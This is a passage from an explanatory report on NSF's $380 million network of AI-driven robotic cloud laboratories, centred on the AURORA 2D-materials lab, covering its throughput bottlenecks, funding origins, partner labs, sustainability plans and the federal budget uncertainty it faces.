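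The correction answers the objection about identification better than the one about novelty. Reviewers accepted the identification of 36 compounds, although Leeman and colleagues had thought that the laboratory misidentified most of its products. The two judgments differ partly because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success. The team no longer claims that the 36 compounds are new to science, which largely concedes the critics' point about novelty.

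The dispute did not change the number of experiments per day, but it reduced the number of compounds by about an eighth and may have reduced the number of discoveries to zero. The "self-driving" part also contributed less than a reader of the headline would expect. Recipes based on published ones produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and the other six came from the software learning from its own failures.

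In 2026 Scientific American reported that the A-Lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Michael Witherell, who directs Berkeley Lab, gives AI the much more modest goal of doubling the pace of science. The two figures are compatible if experiments are only one part of the work. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* says that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate at which researchers discover and make materials.

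### When checking becomes the slow part

Surveys of scientists show the same pattern outside robotic laboratories. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that amounts to working about 1.2 times as fast.

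The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not yet do well.

The savings are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, helped to run the study. But the finding about bottlenecks does not obviously promote Google's products, and OpenAI's researchers make a similar point. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. They warn that gains in some tasks may do little for science overall if other essential tasks remain slow.

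Unlike most of the AI in these surveys, AURORA's robots would do physical experiments, which is where the backlog is. But checking their work could use up much of the time they save. If each robot-made device needed two extra days of human checking, the time per device in the hypothetical example would rise from 7.3 days to 9.3, hardly better than the original 10.

A new backlog could also form inside the laboratory. Li and colleagues' robot took about two hours to make each twisted graphene stack, so it could make about 36 in three days running nonstop. If the refrigerator could test only four devices in that time, about 32 stacks would be left untested, and a faster stacking robot would increase that number.

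The extra stacks would still give the laboratory more to choose from. By the earlier estimate from Li and colleagues' errors, about 31 per cent of stacks aimed at the magic angle would fall within its tolerance, or roughly 11 of the 36. If the laboratory could measure the angles before patterning the circuits, it could send only the best four to the refrigerator. Four stacks picked at random would include about one within tolerance on average. The refrigerator would run no faster, but each cooling would test about three times as many useful devices.

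## Why is the federal government paying for laboratories like this?

The government wants robots to test the growing number of predictions that AI makes, and it wants scientists at many universities to share the machines. NSF has committed $380 million over four years to 20 laboratories, including AURORA. But NSF releases the money one year at a time, and Congress has not settled the agency's budget for 2027. AURORA has also not said how it will cover its running costs once the grant ends.

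### How six laboratories became 20

The programme began partly as a proposal for biology. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, wanted NSF to set up a network of cloud laboratories, according to Michele Hujber of SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy. NSF workshops in October 2023 and January 2024 had also found that automated laboratories needed supporting infrastructure and more early users.

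NSF issued its call for proposals on 16 July 2025 and publicised it in early August (Edwards, *NSF Launches AI-Enabled Programmable Cloud Laboratories Initiative*, 2025). It planned to spend up to $100 million on four to six laboratories, with a limit of $20 million each.

In July 2026 NSF instead announced $380 million for 20 teams. The average award is $19 million, close to the original limit, so the extra money paid for more laboratories rather than bigger ones. NSF didn't explain the increase in its announcement. One plausible reason is the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI in science, which the White House launched four days after the deadline for proposals. NSF now calls the laboratories a core part of its contribution to that mission.

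The headline figure of $400 million includes about $20 million from the Astera Institute. NSF puts Astera's share at "upwards of" $20 million, while *Astera Partnering with the National Science Foundation to Support Open Science* (Moss, 2026) puts it at "up to" $20 million. Both describe the money as matching NSF's, but Astera is giving about $1 for every $19 from NSF.

Arkansas's 17 per cent share of AURORA is about 0.9 per cent of the network's $380 million, or roughly $850,000 of the $95 million the network will get in an average year. NSF is also paying for automated materials research elsewhere. In August 2026 it committed $50 million over six years to two facilities in Texas and Wisconsin, which will offer AI-driven experiments on materials for extreme conditions. Each will get about $4.2 million a year, less than AURORA's $5 million.

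### What Astera wants in return

Astera wants to change how scientists publish. Researchers usually release their data after writing a paper, if at all. Moss would like laboratories to share well-organised data quickly and treat it as a scientific result in its own right. The data should come with metadata, a description of how the laboratory produced it, so that other people and AI agents can reuse it. At AURORA, this could mean publishing a device's measurements and machine settings within days, even if the device never appears in a paper.

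Astera's money will also help the 20 laboratories agree on common data formats. If each pair of laboratories had to make its data compatible separately, six laboratories would need 15 arrangements and 20 would need 190. With a common standard, each laboratory adapts its data only once. Expanding the network made shared standards much more valuable, and probably harder to negotiate.

This is Astera's first direct partnership with the federal government on a scientific programme. NSF says that Astera will work with "selected teams" on open science, but Utah's announcement doesn't mention Astera, so it is unclear whether AURORA is one of them.

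### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommends automated laboratories for several fields, including materials science. According to *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025), the plan's main argument for them is that AI's predictions have little value unless scientists can also run more experiments.

NSF says that its programme "directly implements" a priority of the plan, but the agency posted its call for proposals a week before the plan came out. Officials may have coordinated the two, but the programme did not originate with the plan, which mainly gave it political support.

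President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), puts the Department of Energy in charge of building a platform that combines federal datasets, supercomputers, AI models and tools for automated experiments. Its priority fields include quantum information science and semiconductors, both close to AURORA's work.

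The order also gave the department 240 days to review the robotic laboratories at its own national laboratories and at other participating federal facilities. That deadline fell on 22 July 2026, the day NSF announced its 20 awards. NSF's laboratories will also use the department's platform, according to Science Societies, so data from AURORA could eventually help train AI models on it.

The executive order did not provide any money, since only Congress can do that. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, writes that the mission had no defined budget at first. On the day of NSF's announcement, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. The money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding would fall in 2027.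 So at least some of the $5 billion would probably otherwise have paid for other research.

### The government's reasons

The government's most ambitious reason is to speed up research. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) sets a goal of doubling the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade. That would take growth of about 7 per cent a year, but the announcement does not specify how the department will measure productivity or impact. Robots could help a great deal if the department counts experiments, but the A-Lab's experience suggests that the gain could be much smaller if it counts discoveries.

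The government also presents the programme as part of an international race for what the executive order calls "global technology dominance". The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. This argument is weaker for AURORA than for some other laboratories, because nobody yet knows whether 2D materials will make better quantum computers than ordinary metal films.

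NSF's other reasons are more practical. It expects the laboratories to make experiments easier to reproduce, produce data for training AI, and give students experience with automated equipment. It also hopes start-ups will save money by testing a method on shared machines before buying their own. AURORA could do most of these things even if it never found a new material.

Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the NSF directorate that runs the programme, compares the network to NSFNET, a computer network that NSF built in the 1980s and that became part of the early internet. NSFNET was useful because it let very different computers exchange data in a common format, and NSF wants its laboratories to do the same. But a laboratory that wants to share a crystal has to ship it, whereas computers can copy data perfectly and almost instantly.

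### AURORA's nearest neighbours

At least two of the other 19 laboratories will work on closely related materials. Rice University in Texas leads READINESS, and Pennsylvania State University leads LATTICE. The details in the table come from Rice University's *Accelerating discovery*, Penn State and the University of Utah.

| Laboratory | Award | Main work | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA (Utah) | $20 million | Peeling and stacking crystals, then making and testing devices | 2D materials |
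| READINESS (Rice) | $19.9 million | Growing materials under automatic control | 2D materials, oxide semiconductors and diamond films |
| LATTICE (Penn State) | $20 million | Growing, measuring and improving thin films | Semiconductors and related materials |

AURORA peels a finished crystal, while Rice and Penn State will make the material itself. They will have to control conditions such as temperature, pressure and gas flow, because small changes in any of them can alter the result. Rice plans to try experiments in a digital twin first. Its AI agent will then suggest real experiments and refer uncertain cases to a researcher. Penn State wants to make films that are uniform across a whole wafer. Joan Redwing, who leads LATTICE, already directs a national facility for 2D crystals there.

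The laboratories could therefore complement one another. Mannix and Ye's robot has already stacked grown films quickly. If Penn State could grow films with large enough single crystals, AURORA could stack them, measure the devices at low temperature and report which films worked best. Penn State could then adjust its growing conditions. The films would have to survive the journey, though, and some 2D materials spoil in air.

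Penn State lists the University of Utah among LATTICE's collaborators, which should make such an exchange easier. Penn State doesn't say what Utah will contribute or whether AURORA's team is involved.

Rice and Penn State overlap more with each other than either does with AURORA, since both will grow thin films for electronics and quantum devices. Some overlap is useful, because other researchers have more reason to trust a recipe from Rice if it also works at Penn State. It would be more wasteful for all three teams to write their own software for queueing jobs, controlling instruments and choosing experiments, because much of that work is the same whatever the material.

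The executive order directs agencies to avoid duplicating one another's work, and NSF requires laboratories in the same general field to collaborate. But NSF didn't settle the details of the collaboration until after it had chosen the winners, so the teams now have to coordinate projects they designed without knowing who their partners would be.

### Who benefits from sharing?

A refrigerator for quantum devices is expensive, and a small physics department might use one for only a few weeks a year. Sharing lets many groups use the same machine and specialist staff. Jie Xu, who helps lead a $20 million laboratory for soft materials such as polymers, makes this argument in the University of Chicago's *AI-powered robotic labs at UChicago, Argonne receive $20 million NSF grant*. Xu wants good ideas to go ahead even when researchers' own campuses lack the equipment.

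That laboratory expects to run 100 to 300 experiments a day when it is fully operational, which spreads its cost over many users. AURORA will probably serve fewer people for the same money because each of its devices takes much longer to make and test.

In *AI-Driven Autonomous Labs?*, Agarwal also defends the network as a way to help researchers at rural institutions. Agarwal works for the Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities and had urged Congress to fund laboratories of this kind. AAU members lead 14 of the 20. Agarwal takes this as evidence that research universities are essential to the effort, but it also means most of the equipment will be at universities that already had a lot.

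NSF's rules made this uneven distribution likely, because only organisations with existing facilities could apply. The rule saves money and time, since nobody has to build a facility from scratch. Remote access is supposed to make up for the unevenness, but it may not do so fully. At the new facilities in Texas and Wisconsin, NSF expects only 10 to 20 per cent of visiting scientists to come from institutions that spend comparatively little on research. AURORA could attract a larger share because remote users don't have to travel, but it will still have to find and train these users.

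Students at a regional laboratory like the one in Fayetteville can learn to repair a robot or redesign a stamp by working on the machine itself, which they can't do through remote access. Because AURORA tests new equipment at Arkansas, there should be more of this work there than at a site that only ran finished routines.

### What happens after four years?

NSF wants the laboratories to keep running without federal money once their grants end, and each applicant had to explain how it would do this. NSF made the financial plan a key criterion in judging proposals. AURORA has not published its plan.

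The grants can pay for the recurring costs of operating staff, maintenance, supplies and user support, but not for buildings or utilities, which the universities must already cover in other ways.

Arkansas's share would not support a large team. MonArk has listed six full-time staff in the past. At an assumed $120,000 each per year, including benefits, six people would take $720,000 of the $850,000, leaving little for equipment. Arkansas could also run short of money before Utah does, because the current term of MonArk's original grant ends in August 2027.

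User fees could replace the grant, but the fee per device would depend heavily on how many devices the laboratory made. Suppose AURORA cost $2 million a year to run after 2030 (again an invented figure). To cover that, it would have to charge $10,000 per device if it made 200 a year, or $40,000 if it made only 50. Companies might pay $40,000 for a useful prototype, but a community college probably couldn't, so fees high enough to keep AURORA open could exclude some of the people it is meant to serve.

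The timetable makes it harder to attract paying customers, because AURORA will have only about the last two years of the grant to show most outside users that the service is worth buying. The alternatives are support from the universities, contracts with industry or another federal grant. A new grant would keep prices low but would not meet NSF's goal of making the laboratory self-supporting.

### Can NSF keep paying until then?

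NSF made the programme subject to future appropriations, so funding for AURORA's later years is not guaranteed. NSF received $8.75 billion for 2026. For 2027, President Trump asked Congress to cut this by more than half, to $4 billion, according to George Mason University. AIP's *The Week of May 4, 2026* (2026) reports that the House bill would provide $7 billion, a cut of 20 per cent.

Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House appropriations committee, said the bill "right-sizes government" and returns agencies to their core missions. Grace Meng, a Democrat on the committee, argued for "doubling down" on science instead.

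The Senate's draft would give NSF a modest increase, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). Scientific American reports that the previous year's final figures were closer to the Senate's proposals than to the House's, which is some reason to expect a smaller cut than the House wants. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and Congress was still negotiating in November.

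If Congress adopted the House figure and NSF cut every award by the same proportion, AURORA would lose $1 million a year and Arkansas about $170,000. But NSF might well protect its AI programmes. Zhang found that the administration's 2026 request added money for AI in many parts of NSF whose total budgets it proposed to cut by 40 to 75 per cent.

Congress's approval does not guarantee that NSF will spend the money as intended. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants. He said he did not know the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded.

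Some critics object to what NSF is cutting while it expands programmes like this one. Raj Korpan argues in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* that the administration is "gutting" the agency its AI plan relies on. Widder (2026) reports in *IMHO* that NSF's research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, but the budget of the directorate that runs the cloud laboratories rose by 46 per cent, from $618 million to $901 million. Six older directorates, covering fields such as biology, engineering and the physical sciences, lost a combined $860 million.

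Widder has spent a career advocating for NSF and wants Congress to protect the older directorates. The figures do not show that cloud laboratories caused all of those directorates' losses. By Widder's account, the growing directorate gained only about a third of what the others lost, and most of the rest went to other parts of NSF. The 20 laboratories' average cost of $95 million a year is about a ninth of the $860 million.

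These cuts could still hurt AURORA, even if its own grant is safe. A physicist who wants to use its robots needs money to pay students to plan the experiments and analyse the results, and that money often comes from the ordinary research grants that NSF has been cutting. If enough of those grants disappear, AURORA could have too few people able to use its machines.
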